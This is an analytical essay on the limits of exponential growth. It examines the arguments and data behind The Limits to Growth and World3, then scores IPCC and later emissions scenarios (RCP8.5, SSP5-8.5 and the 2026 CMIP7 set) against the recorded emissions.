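Exponential growth in energy use on Earth has to end within centuries, because people could not survive the temperatures it would cause. This holds for any energy source that adds heat to the planet, as fossil and nuclear energy do. Solar and wind power mostly use energy that would have become heat anyway, but the supply of sunlight limits their growth. These limits on energy use don't mean the economy must stop growing, unless each unit of output requires some minimum amount of energy.

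The argument gives a latest possible date for the end of exponential growth. It is not a forecast of when growth will slow, at what level or why. World energy use could level off in 2040 or in 2400 without contradicting it.

Von Foerster's equation shows how loose such a limit can be. According to Slashdot, demographers objected that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. Under the equation, each doubling takes about half the time left until the population becomes infinite, so the doubling time falls to nine months in the spring of 2025, when there would be about 120 billion people. The objection therefore proved in 1960 that population would have to leave the curve by 2025, but the growth rate had already left it in the 1970s.

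## Taking apart a forecast of doom: The Limits to Growth

Waste heat shows only that exponential growth must end within centuries. *The Limits to Growth*, published in March 1972, forecast that if growth continued as before, it would reach its limit within a hundred years, and population and industry would then suddenly decline. The Club of Rome, a group of about 70 businesspeople, scientists and officials, had commissioned the study from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By 1976, more than 2.4 million copies were in print, according to *Limits to the Growth Debate* (Gordon, 1976).

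Without the computer model that made it famous, the argument has four premises:

- Harm, such as pollution, grows exponentially.
- The amount of harm the planet can bear is fixed.
- Remedies grow linearly or come in single steps.
- Growth keeps these forms until harm reaches the limit.

If all four are true, harm must reach the limit, and proving this doesn't require a computer. The disagreement is about whether they are true, and the answer differs by pollutant.

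Thomas Malthus made a similar argument about food in 1798. More's *Limits of Limits to Growth* summarizes it as unchecked population growing geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) while food supply grows arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). These are exponential and linear growth in steps, which Malthus took to be 25 years each. After a century there would be 16 units of people and enough food for only five. He didn't expect this to happen, because hunger, disease and other checks would hold population down to what the food supply allowed.

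World population has grown from about one billion in 1798 to 8.3 billion. Malthus's straight line for food, extended to 2026, gives about ten times the 1798 supply, which would have been enough. His doubling time for population was much further off. It implied nine doublings since 1798, but there have been about three. In recent decades, population growth has slowed mainly because people chose to have smaller families, at a time when food per person was rising. This weakens the reply Malthus could have made, that the checks had worked.

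### The time to reach a limit

If harm is now x, grows at a continuous rate r and has a limit L, it reaches the limit after

T = ln(L/x)/r

years. This comes from solving xe^(rT) = L for T. Doubling the limit adds ln 2/r years, which is exactly one doubling time, however large the limit was to begin with.

Meadows and colleagues illustrate this with a French children's riddle. A water lily doubles in size every day and would cover a pond in 30 days. On day 29 it covers only half the pond, and a pond twice as large would be covered on day 31. They conclude that precise estimates of the Earth's limits hardly matter as long as growth is exponential. The growth rate matters much more, since halving it doubles the time left.

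This works only if the limit stays fixed or moves once. In the next table, harm starts at a tenth of the limit and grows by 4% a year.

| What happens to the limit | Years until harm reaches it |
|---|---|
| It stays fixed | 58 |
| It doubles once | 75 |
| It rises by 1% a year | 77 |
| It rises linearly, by 4% of its present level every year | 97 |
| It rises by 3% a year | 230 |
| It rises by 4% a year or more | never |

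*Calculated with continuous compounding.*

The linearly rising limit and the harm both grow by 4% at first, but the limit's percentage growth rate then falls, and the harm overtakes it within a century. If the limit instead rises exponentially at rate g, the harm reaches it after time T = ln(L/x)/(r − g), or never if g is at least as large as r. Better technology has the same effect as a higher limit, because halving the pollution per unit of output allows twice the output. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on whether remedies keep compounding.

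The result also depends on harm growing exponentially. If harm grew linearly, by 4% of its present level each year, it would reach the fixed limit in 225 years and the doubled limit in 475 years.

Growth could slow gradually as it approached a limit, so a limit alone doesn't cause a collapse. Meadows and colleagues expected an overshoot because of delays, such as the years between the release of a pollutant like DDT and its effects. If harm grows exponentially at a yearly rate r and people respond only D years after it passes the limit, it will have reached e^(rD) times the limit. With growth of 4% and a delay of 20 years, that is 2.2 times. The linear harm from the previous paragraph would be only 8% above the limit after the same delay.

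### Chromium and gold

For a mineral, the limit applies to everything people have dug up so far. If reserves would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, they last

ln(rs + 1)/r

years. In 1970 the world's known chromium reserves were 775 million tonnes, and mines produced 1.85 million tonnes a year, so the reserves would have lasted about 420 years at constant use. Use was growing by 2.6% a year, which reduces the figure to 95 years. With five times the reserves it is 154 years. Even if people recycled all chromium from 1970 onwards and lost none of it, demand would exceed the entire stock after about 235 years.

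Meadows and colleagues then replaced this formula with a more realistic model, in which chromium gets more expensive as the good ores run out and users switch to other metals. Chromium use rises, peaks and declines, and after 125 years the last 5% of the reserves costs too much to mine. With twice the reserves in 1970, this would take 145 years. The extra 20 years are a little less than the 27 years it takes for use to double at 2.6% growth a year.

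The arithmetic is right, but known reserves are a poor measure of a limit. They include only ore that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so exploration and better methods increase them. According to the book's table, gold would last 9 years if use kept growing, or 29 years with five times the reserves. The table listed reserves of about 11,000 tonnes, and mines have since produced more than ten times that amount.

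Meadows and colleagues wrote that actual availability would depend on much more complicated factors, and they did not present these figures as forecasts, but many readers took them that way. *Notes on “The Limits to Growth” and surrounding material* quotes the physicist Graham Turner, who found that critics had for decades falsely accused the book of predicting exhausted resources and a collapse by 2000.

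### How World3 handled pollution

World3, the computer model behind the book, links population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution through about a hundred cause-and-effect relationships. It extended World2, a smaller model by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester.

Pollution in World3 is a single stock representing all long-lived pollutants that spread around the world, including lead, mercury, asbestos, stable pesticides and radioactive isotopes. Industry and farming add to it, and the environment slowly makes it harmless, but too much pollution overloads this process. High levels shorten lives and reduce harvests.

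The team had hardly any data on how global pollution affects life expectancy, so they drew a curve by judgment. On this curve, ten times the 1970 level of pollution has almost no effect, and a hundred times has a large one. They tried other curves and reported that these didn't change the model's general behaviour.

The next table shows how growth ends in the main runs without deliberate limits on population and capital.

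| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run, with no major changes | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, each unit of output needs a quarter as much | Pollution |
| The same, and each unit of output causes a quarter as much pollution | Food shortage |
| The same, and crop yields double | Pollution |
| Perfect birth control instead of doubled yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
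| All of these changes together | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution |

*The changes in technology and birth control begin in 1975. Growth ends before 2100 in every run.*

The three-quarters cut in pollution happens once, in 1975, with no further improvement. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) describes it as a cut in total pollution to a quarter of its 1970 level, but it applies to pollution per unit of output, so the total can rise again. In the run with doubled yields, industry soon produces four times as much, which cancels the whole gain. Output has to double twice to offset a fourfold cut, which takes 20 years if it grows by 7% a year, as world industry did in the 1960s, and 46 years if it grows by 3%.

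Meadows and colleagues thought that cutting pollution by more than three quarters was probably unrealistic, because each further cut costs more. Removing all the organic waste from a sugar factory's water would cost 100 times as much as removing 30% of it. In one American city, cutting sulphur dioxide by 42% and particles by 66% would cost $7.5 million. Raising these cuts to 48% and 69% would cost $26 million.

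Such cost curves describe the equipment available at one time, and for some pollutants the cap turned out to be far too low. American lead emissions have fallen by more than 99% since 1970, mostly because refiners stopped adding lead to petrol, rather than because cars filtered more of it out of the exhaust. American sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by more than 90% while the economy has roughly quadrupled.

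The cap was far too pessimistic for lead, but so far it has been optimistic for carbon dioxide. The world's fossil CO2 emissions have grown about 2.6-fold since 1970 and its economy about fivefold, so emissions per unit of output have fallen by only about half in 55 years.

### The objection to unequal growth

Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972) made the best-known attack on the book in a *New York Times* review a month after its publication. They objected that World3 lets needs and stresses grow exponentially but limits technical progress to a few fixed improvements: a doubling of resources, a doubling of yields and a three-quarters cut in pollution. This difference leads to collapse whatever the other numbers are.

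They also pointed out that economists' best estimates showed technical progress itself growing exponentially. World3 had no prices, which in reality encourage people to save scarce materials and look for substitutes, although the separate chromium model did include rising costs. Forrester had also published a run of World2 in which crowding slowed population growth to zero before any collapse. Meadows and colleagues didn't discuss that run. According to the review, crowding raises birth rates in World3, and pollution is harder to control than in World2.

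The reviewers also made bold assumptions. They wrote that people would probably be using controlled nuclear fusion within 50 years, but no fusion plant was supplying electricity by 2022. Their claim about exponential progress also looks weaker now. *Is Growth Additive?*, by Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, finds that a straight line forecasts productivity better than an exponential in most countries. But slower productivity growth also slows the economy and its pollution, so it doesn't justify a model that pairs exponential output with fixed steps in technology.

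Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker (sometimes misspelled "Riker"), economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, put the objection most briefly. In testimony to the US Congress in 1973, they said that Meadows and colleagues "load their case by letting some things grow exponentially and others not." Attributions of this sentence differ. The *Times* review makes the same point but doesn't contain the sentence. Kneese and Ridker had also reviewed the book in *The Washington Post* on the day it came out, so the wording may be older than the testimony. Their colleague Gordon quotes another passage from that review, in which they say that any realism in the model soon fades but "the computer keeps right on charting precise lines."

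Gordon agreed with Meadows and colleagues that exponential growth can't last. World income per person was about $900 in the mid-1970s and had been growing by 3.1% a year. At that rate it would reach $42,000 by 2100 and more than $9 million by 2276, excluding inflation. Gordon thought people's attitudes to income would change long before then, and expected most growth to follow an S-shaped curve. This directly challenges the premise that growth stays exponential until it hits a limit, although Gordon gave no reason why the curve should bend early enough.

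### Reruns with steady progress

Robert Boyd tested the objection in a short paper in *Science* in August 1972. He added technology to Forrester's World2 as a variable that keeps growing and gradually reduces pollution and the need for resources. He also changed the link between living standards and births to match what technological optimists believe. With these changes, the model no longer produced a collapse. Boyd concluded that the model couldn't settle the argument, because it produced each side's answer when given that side's assumptions.

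A group at the University of Sussex ran similar tests on World3 for *Models of Doom* (1973), using technical documentation that the public didn't get until 1974. When they let resources, recycling and pollution control improve by a small percentage every year, the improvements postponed the collapse indefinitely, as long as they kept up with growth. This matches the last row of the table of rising limits, but in a much larger model.

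The Sussex group also objected to treating all pollution as one substance. Local pollution is visible, people complain about it, and governments can act on it. A single global stock leaves out that response. According to Hecox, who quotes the book's chapter on pollution, the critics thought the single stock drew attention away from urgent problems that could still be solved and towards "an imaginary race against time."

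Meadows and colleagues answered that the critics were applying "micro reasoning to macro problems" and hadn't offered a model of their own. They had a point about the missing model, because showing that steady progress would prevent a collapse doesn't show that it will happen or who will pay for it. Hecox also thought the critics had failed to deal with the delay before people recognize a problem. But the reruns did refute a stronger claim in the book, that growth ended in collapse under every technological change the team had tested, since the team had tested only changes that stop.

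The economist William Nordhaus published the most thorough economic critique, "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data," in 1973. It criticized World2, but many of its points also apply to World3. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not drawn the model's relationships from data, and that some contradicted the evidence. In World2, for example, more food per person raises birth rates, whereas richer countries generally have lower ones. The model also left out technical progress and the substitution of plentiful materials for scarce ones.

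Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus was wrong to compare World2's food curve with data from real countries. The curve shows the effect of food alone, with everything else held constant, while real countries differ in income, crowding and food all at once. They argued that the complete model does produce falling birth rates as living standards rise. This is a fair defence of the birth rates, but it doesn't address the model's lack of technical progress, which affects the result more.

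Despite the model's failure, Nordhaus (1992) calls it reckless to dismiss ecological concerns out of hand, because earlier false alarms do "not mean that the woods are safe."

### Projection or forecast

The main defence of the book is that its projections were conditional. Meadows and colleagues wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction" and left the vertical scales off their charts so that nobody would read exact values from them. They also said the model was valid only until growth ends, because people would change their behaviour in a collapse. *Notes on “The Limits to Growth” and surrounding material* finds the book's claims carefully qualified because of these caveats.

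*The Limits to Growth* projected that if death rates kept falling and birth rates did not, the world's population would quadruple in 60 years, to about 14 billion by the early 2030s. The population is now 8.3 billion, but the projection wasn't wrong, because it assumed that birth rates would not fall, and they did.

In other passages, Meadows and colleagues went further. They wrote that they suspected growth could not continue for another hundred years, and that even the most optimistic technology in their model had not postponed the decline beyond 2100. They also said they had made the most optimistic assumptions they could about unknown quantities. If that is right, the result is very close to a forecast, because the only remaining condition is whether people deliberately stop growth. The defence that the results were conditional therefore works for the individual runs, but not for the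 book's claim that technology alone couldn't prevent a collapse.

### Was every pollutant growing exponentially?

Meadows and colleagues based their premise that harm grows exponentially on pollution data. They wrote that virtually every pollutant measured over time appeared to be increasing exponentially, and they supported this with seven charts.

The charts are weaker evidence than they look. Only those for atmospheric CO2, salts in Lake Ontario and lead in Greenland ice show a pollutant measured in the environment. The charts for waste heat in Los Angeles and American nuclear power mostly show expected future growth. The Baltic Sea chart shows falling oxygen, which is an effect of pollution, and the mercury chart shows how much American industry used rather than how much it released.

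The text also gives the increase in Greenland lead as "300 percent yearly since 1940," an error that checking against the chart would have revealed. At that rate, lead would have multiplied by about a billion billion in 30 years. The intended figure was presumably 300% over the whole period, which is a little under 5% a year.

"Virtually every pollutant" was an exaggeration. Many pollutants were increasing quickly in 1972, but several well-measured ones were already falling. Much less strontium-90, a radioactive isotope from nuclear weapons tests, fell to earth after 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. American use of DDT had fallen by more than 80% since its 1959 peak. London's coal smoke had been declining since the 1950s.

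The next table extends the plotted series to the present, except for waste heat in Los Angeles, which was largely a projection for one city.

| Series in the book | What happened afterwards | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric CO2 | Rose from about 326 ppm in 1970 to about 428 ppm in 2026 | Fossil fuel use kept growing |
| US nuclear capacity, expected to pass 900 gigawatts by 2000 | Reached about 98 gigawatts in 2000 and has stayed near that level | Slower growth in electricity demand, high costs, and opposition after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident |
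| US nuclear waste | Spent fuel grows by about 2,000 tonnes a year and totals about 90,000 tonnes | Reactors keep running, and there is no permanent storage site |
| US mercury use | Fell from about 2,600 tonnes in 1968 to under 400 tonnes by the late 1990s | Industry removed mercury from paint and batteries, and chlorine plants changed or closed |
| Lead in Greenland ice | Fell by a factor of about 7.5 between the late 1960s and the late 1980s | Less lead in petrol |
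| Salts in Lake Ontario | Chloride peaked around the 1970s, fell, and later began to rise again | Less industrial discharge, then more road salt |
| Oxygen in the deep Baltic | Recovered for a time around 1990, then fell further over large areas | Decades of accumulated nutrients, and little exchange with the open sea |

None of the seven series continued along its exponential curve. CO2 came closest, but it rose faster than the book's text implied. Meadows and colleagues gave the increase as 0.2% a year, which would have led to only about 364 ppm in 2026. The rate was that low because they measured the increase against the whole concentration instead of the excess over the pre-industrial level. A separate calculation on the book's CO2 chart was more accurate over a shorter period, giving 380 ppm for 2000, when the actual level was about 370 ppm.

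The Limits to Growth expressed the hope that nuclear power would replace fossil fuels and stop the rise in CO2 before it had any measurable effect on the climate, so its curves for radioactive waste and CO2 were linked. American nuclear capacity reached only about a ninth of the expected level, which meant far less radioactive waste than feared and more coal smoke and CO2 than hoped. Spent fuel is also a simple example of a stock that grows linearly because the flow into it is roughly constant.

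Mercury and lead were already falling when the book appeared. American mercury use peaked in the 1960s, and Claude Boutron and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 1991 that lead levels in Greenland had been falling since the late 1960s. The data available to Meadows and colleagues ended just before the change, much like the emissions record up to 1973.

The pollutants that declined, mercury and lead, were ingredients in particular products, and manufacturers could replace them without giving up the products. CO2, by contrast, comes from the economy's main energy source. Countries around the Baltic have reduced the nutrients they release since the 1980s, but the sea still contains what they released before. Warnings such as the book's may have helped cause the declines, but its seven charts of rising curves did not show which curves would keep rising.

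### Comparing World3 with later data

The book's defenders often point out that the world has followed its standard run. In 2008, Turner compared the runs with data for 1970–2000 and found that the standard run, which ends in collapse in the 21st century, matched almost all of the data well.

In *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison using newer data, ten variables and four scenarios from a later version of World3. Two scenarios fitted the data best: one with twice the resources, in which pollution causes a collapse, and one with rapid technical progress, in which output declines but nothing collapses. The scenario in which people deliberately limit growth fitted worst. In the technology scenario, pollution per unit of output can keep falling by a few per cent every year, and output declines because of the cost of the technology. At least some scenarios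 in the later version thus no longer used the single-step remedy that critics attacked in 1972, and the result was much milder.

In 2023, Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to fit data up to 2022. The recalibrated model still shows overshoot and collapse, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

These comparisons are good evidence that World3 described growth up to about 2020 reasonably well. They provide very little evidence about what comes next because, as Herrington noted, the scenarios had hardly diverged by then. If a collapse scenario and a levelling-off scenario predict the observed data equally well, the data can't favour either. Someone who gave the collapse a 30% chance before seeing the data should still give it 30% afterwards. Foresight Institute's *Acolytes of neo-Malthusian Apocalypticism*, a hostile critique, makes this point about food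 and industrial output per person, finding the data equally consistent with an ordinary growth curve.

The match for pollution also depends on what researchers measure. World3's pollution includes lead, mercury and pesticides, but Turner used CO2 to represent it, and Herrington used CO2 and plastic production. Both have kept rising. Lead in Greenland ice would have given the opposite result. CO2 is a defensible choice because it is probably the most dangerous long-lived pollutant today, but of the pollutants in the book's charts, it was also the one that best supported the forecast.

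Recalibration refits World3's parameters to the latest data, so the model will match that data whether or not its structure is right, and that structure strongly favours overshoot. The peaks moved later, much as each new fit of von Foerster's population curve delayed the year when population would become infinite. But the peaks moved by only a few years, which could equally be the result of better data.

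The turning points are a real test of the model, and the first are due about now. In the standard run, as Passell and colleagues described it, income per person starts to fall around 2020, but it rose by about 2.2% in 2025. This counts against the standard run, but not heavily, because Meadows and colleagues said the exact timing wasn't meaningful, and the recalibrated model puts the peak later. If income and food per person are still rising in the 2040s, it will be much harder to defend the model by moving the date again.

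## Scoring emissions scenarios against the record

World3 was very hard to test against later data because its scenarios had barely diverged by 2020. The emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has relied on are easier to score. The first set dates from 1990, and the scenarios usually include figures for population, income, energy and emissions.

The simplest score is the gap between projected and recorded emissions. A small gap can mislead, because errors in the drivers can cancel, as in this invented example:

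| Growth per year | Projected | Recorded | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| Income per person | 2.5% | 1.5% | +1.0 |
| Energy intensity | −2.0% | −1.0% | −1.0 |
| Carbon intensity | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| **Emissions** | **1.5%** | **1.5%** | **0** |

The total is exactly right, but projected income grows too fast and projected energy intensity falls too fast. Nothing keeps these two errors equal. If energy intensity later began to fall by 2% a year, as projected, while income growth stayed at 1.5%, the total's projected growth rate would be a percentage point too high every year, and after 70 years the projected total would be twice the actual one.

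A careful scorer compares total emissions first and then each driver, for the world and for each region. It also helps to rerun the original calculation with the recorded population and income. If the emissions then come out right, the method was sound and only the assumptions were wrong.

### Scenario sets since 1990

The IPCC published sets of scenarios in 1990, 1992 and 2000. Researchers outside the IPCC then wrote the next two, the representative concentration pathways (RCPs) around 2011 and the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs) around 2017. Fossil CO2 emissions up to 2019 grew at a rate near the middle of the full range in most of these sets.

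The 1992 scenario IS92a has proved especially accurate. It projected total CO2 emissions of about 45 billion tonnes in 2025, and the current record shows 42.8 billion. The lowest and highest scenarios in the same set projected about 32 and 55 billion.

IS92a was less accurate for individual regions than for the world as a whole. Across the scenario sets, rich countries have generally emitted less than the middle scenarios projected and the rest of the world has emitted more, so the errors partly cancel in the global total. Trade explains some of this. When emissions are counted where goods are consumed, those of rich countries were closer to the medium-high and high scenarios.

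Burgess and colleagues found a poorer match when they scored only baseline scenarios, which assume no climate policy. From 2005 to 2017, energy-related CO2 emissions grew more slowly than in 83% of the baselines in the IPCC's 2014 report and 73% of the SSP baselines. Population growth and the world's energy intensity were close to the projections. Carbon intensity fell slightly faster than projected in most regions. The largest error was in income per person, which grew more slowly than in every SSP baseline in every region.

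The financial crisis explains the error in rich countries, which almost disappears if 2008 and 2009 are left out. Leaving out those years makes little difference elsewhere, except in the former Soviet Union.

Burgess and colleagues also calculated how fast income would have to grow to catch up with the scenarios. If a scenario's annual income growth was one percentage point too high from 2005 to 2020, income would have to grow 0.75 points a year faster than projected to catch up by 2040, because 15 years of error would have to be recovered in 20. Catching up by 2100 would take only 0.19 extra points a year. They thought even this unlikely, partly because populations are aging and partly because past economic forecasts have tended to be too high.

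In a 2017 comparison, Felix Pretis and Max Roser found errors in the opposite direction. Emissions intensity had not fallen in the 2000s as the IPCC's earlier scenarios projected, and those scenarios had also underestimated growth in parts of Asia.

Emissions can be near the middle of the range, below most baselines and above some older projections at the same time, because the comparisons cover different scenarios and years:

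| Comparison | Scenarios | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in fossil CO2 | All, including those with climate policy | From 1990 | Near the middle |
| Burgess and colleagues | Baselines only | From 2005 | Emissions and income mostly too high |
| Pretis and Roser | Mainly older sets | Up to about 2010 | Emissions intensity too low, and growth too low in places |

Fossil emissions grew by 0.6% a year from 1992 to 1998, 2.6% from 1999 to 2012 and 0.8% from 2013 to 2018. The 2000 set was written after several slow years, just before growth sped up. The baselines that Burgess and colleagues scored mostly start in 2005, during the fast period, and the scoring period includes the slowdown that followed. Over three decades, the fast and slow periods roughly average out.

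Scenario authors may therefore have favoured growth rates close to those of their own decade, as American electricity forecasters did in the 1970s. Two cases are not much evidence for this, but they show that a scenario's score can change completely within ten years. In 2007, when Raupach and colleagues reported the surge, critics were complaining that the IPCC's scenarios were too low.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

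The complaint that scenarios are too high is mostly about RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5. The number 8.5 is the radiative forcing in 2100, the extra heat trapped in the atmosphere, measured in watts per square metre. Doubling the CO2 concentration adds about 4, so 8.5 is slightly more than two doublings.

In RCP8.5, CO2 emissions roughly triple by 2100 and coal use rises about fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster write in *On the death of RCP8.5* that people in the scenario turn coal into vehicle fuel when oil runs short later in the century. The scenario has 12 billion people in 2100, with slow income growth and little progress in energy efficiency.

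SSP5-8.5 reaches the same forcing with nearly opposite drivers. Its population is a little over seven billion in 2100, but people quickly become rich by burning fossil fuels. The United Nations now expects 10.2 billion people in 2100, about halfway between the two scenarios' figures. A scorer who looked only at the forcing would treat the two scenarios as the same.

RCP8.5 was a high baseline from the start. The researchers who selected it placed it around the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios available at the time. Some of the other baselines had emissions as low as those in RCP4.5, even without climate policy.

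Hausfather and colleagues blame a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the modellers themselves, Keywan Riahi and colleagues, described RCP8.5 as a fairly conservative business-as-usual case in their 2011 paper on it.

The small number of pathways also encouraged the label. Climate scientists had only four RCPs, and the next one below RCP8.5 was RCP6.0. Burgess and colleagues note that the median baseline in the IPCC's 2014 report was closer to RCP8.5 than to any of the other three. Someone who needed a single pathway for a world without climate policy could reasonably have picked RCP8.5.

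An analyst in 2011 could also have seen RCP8.5 as a cautious extension of recent growth. Fossil CO2 emissions rose by an average of 0.78 billion tonnes a year between 2000 and 2010. Continuing that increase in a straight line gives 104 billion tonnes in 2100, close to the 105 billion or so in RCP8.5. Continuing the same decade's percentage growth would give more than three times as much.

Major reports reinforced this impression without using the phrase. The IPCC's 2019 report on the oceans focused on RCP2.6 and RCP8.5, and the 2018 US National Climate Assessment focused on RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. Readers could easily take RCP8.5 as the future without climate policy, and the difference between it and the lower pathway as the benefit of acting.

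The label had prominent defenders as late as 2021. *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) quotes Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, as writing that calling RCP8.5 a business-as-usual pathway with no climate policies "remains 100% accurate". They were right that it contains no climate policy, but the same is true of many scenarios with much lower emissions.

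### Coal reserves and cumulative emissions

In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the assumed fivefold increase. Energy models had treated coal as a nearly unlimited backup fuel that would replace oil and gas as they became scarce, but estimates of recoverable coal had been shrinking.

As a claim about physical scarcity, this objection has the same weakness as the reserve figures in *The Limits to Growth*, because known reserves can grow. It is stronger as an economic claim. For coal use to grow fivefold, people would have to choose coal over the alternatives for most of a century, and those alternatives have become much cheaper since 2011. Global coal use has also roughly levelled off.

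In 2020, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 by adding up emissions instead of comparing single years. This is a sensible check because cumulative emissions largely determine warming. They found that total CO2 emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of RCP8.5, and they expected it to remain the closest of the four pathways up to 2050.

However, the match to 2020 is weak evidence about the rest of the century, because the scenarios' cumulative totals separate slowly. Suppose two scenarios start at the same level, and emissions grow by 1% a year in one and 2% in the other. After 15 years, their yearly emissions differ by 16% but their totals by only 8%. Recorded emissions for 2005–2020 were also close to the totals in several other scenarios, including IS92a.

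The match between RCP8.5 and projected emissions to 2050 depends on deforestation and other land-use change. Burgess and colleagues point out that projected fossil emissions fall short of RCP8.5. Schwalm and colleagues made up the difference by assuming higher land-use emissions than any of the SSPs do. Land-use emissions have declined over the past decade, despite a rise in 2026.

### The new scenarios of 2026

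In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, climate-modelling groups run the same few scenarios so that they can compare results. The project's seventh round, CMIP7, will supply results for the next IPCC report. In April 2026, the committee that designs the scenarios published its plan for that round, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues, 2026). The committee wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends.

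The announcement quickly became political. Eos, a science news magazine, reports that President Donald Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE" and attributed the decision to the United Nations' top climate committee. The scenarios' designers are a research group under the World Climate Research Programme, not the IPCC. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026) describes the change in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* as normal updating before a new round of simulations.

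The committee replaced the old scenarios with seven new ones. The highest, called High, assumes that governments roll back climate policies and that progress in clean energy slows. Medium assumes that the policies in force in 2025 continue, and it excludes pledges not yet backed by law. None of the seven describes a world without any climate policy, as the old baselines did.

| | SSP5-8.5 | High | Medium |
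|---|---|---|---|
| Total CO2 emissions in 2100 | 126 | 55 | 34 |
| Cumulative emissions, 2024–2100 | 7,600 | 3,820 | 2,810 |
| Average yearly change, 2025–2100 | +1.4% | +0.3% | −0.3% |
| Median warming in 2100 | 4.7°C | 3.3°C | 2.9°C |

*Emissions in billion tonnes of CO2. The yearly changes start from recorded emissions of 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025.*

The emissions and warming figures come from *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather 2026). Hausfather ran the scenarios through a simple climate model called FaIR, and full climate models may give somewhat different temperatures. The highest scenarios in the three previous generations all led to between 4.6 and 4.9°C of warming in the same model, so CMIP7 brings the first large reduction at the top of the range. Hausfather and colleagues attribute only about 0.7°C of the difference between RCP8.5 and the Medium scenario to progress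 in policy and technology, since RCP8.5 was never the expected outcome.

The drivers have changed as well. In most of the updated pathways, income per person in 2100 is 10 to 25% lower than before, a change in the direction that the scores by Burgess and colleagues suggested. Population is higher in nearly all of them, and the middle pathway now has 9.9 billion people in 2100, a billion more than in the original version.

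Van Vuuren and colleagues use "plausible" for outcomes whose likelihood is not negligible, and they say that judging a scenario plausible or implausible is subjective. They assign no probabilities, because the available methods require choices on which researchers don't agree. Their scenarios also leave out damage from climate change, which could slow the economy and reduce its emissions, especially in the High scenario.

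The High scenario still uses more fossil fuel than the known reserves contain, but less than estimates of all the deposits that might exist. So Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's objection also applies to it, though much less strongly.

The upper limit has already fallen once. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) compares cumulative fossil CO2 emissions up to 2100 in the illustrative version of High from April with those in the final version from July. The total fell by about a fifth, from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes. The April figures were placeholders until the energy models had run, so the drop did not reflect new evidence about the world. But its size shows that very different totals can be described "as high as plausible".

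Extrapolating recent trends gives results surprisingly close to High. Total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3% a year in the past decade, and at that rate they would reach 54 billion tonnes in 2100. Fossil emissions have risen by 0.34 billion tonnes a year since 2010. If they kept rising by that amount, they would reach 64 billion tonnes in 2100, compared with about 53 billion in High. If total emissions instead grew by 1.7% a year, as they did in the decade to 2015, they would reach about 150 billion tonnes, more than in SSP5-8.5.

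The emissions record alone therefore gives little reason to call the High scenario extreme. It is extreme only if the recent trend is about to bend downwards. The designers have reasons to expect this, since clean energy is cheap and many policies are already law.

### Whether High is still too high

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and co-author of the study by Burgess and colleagues, thinks the new set is a great improvement but that its highest scenario is still flawed. In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (Pielke, 2026), he accepts that scenario's coal use as unlikely but plausible. In the scenario, coal use reaches one and a half times its 2025 level by 2100 and keeps about its present 27% share of energy.

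Pielke objects to the carbon intensity of energy in the High scenario. Extending Ausubel's work on this trend, he finds that carbon intensity fell 0.40% a year from 1900 to 2024. In High, it follows the trend until about 2050 and then stops falling. It ends at 0.471 tonnes of carbon per kilowatt-year (a kilowatt used continuously for a year), whereas the long-run trend would lead to 0.370.

If the rest of High stayed the same, following the trend would lower its fossil emissions in 2100 by about a fifth, from 53 to 42 billion tonnes. The lower figure is only about 10% above today's level, so the objection matters.

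However, the answer depends on which years define the trend. In Pielke's figures, carbon intensity fell from 0.554 in 1990 to 0.516 in 2024, or only 0.21% a year. At that rate, it would reach about 0.44 in 2100, and High's fossil emissions would be 50 billion tonnes, a difference of only about 6% from the actual scenario.

Van Vuuren and colleagues also designed High to depart from current trends. Their storyline includes trade barriers, national rivalry and little development of low-emission technology, and under those conditions a stall is possible. They don't explain why it would begin around 2050 and last half a century. Pielke fairly criticizes them for publishing no formal analysis of plausibility.

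Medium may be somewhat high too. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts warming under current policies at 2.7°C in 2100, compared with 2.9°C for Medium. Climate Action Tracker raised its estimate from 2.6°C because it found that progress had stalled.

*Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* (Pielke, 2026) tests the plausibility of 1,318 scenarios from the IPCC's latest collection by how fast fossil CO2 emissions grow in each between 2005 and 2050. A scenario passes if its rate is within 0.1 or 0.3 percentage points of the recorded rate or the rate in the International Energy Agency's outlook. The scenarios that pass have a median warming of 2.1°C in 2100, and none has a central estimate above 3°C. The Medium scenario is just outside the group.

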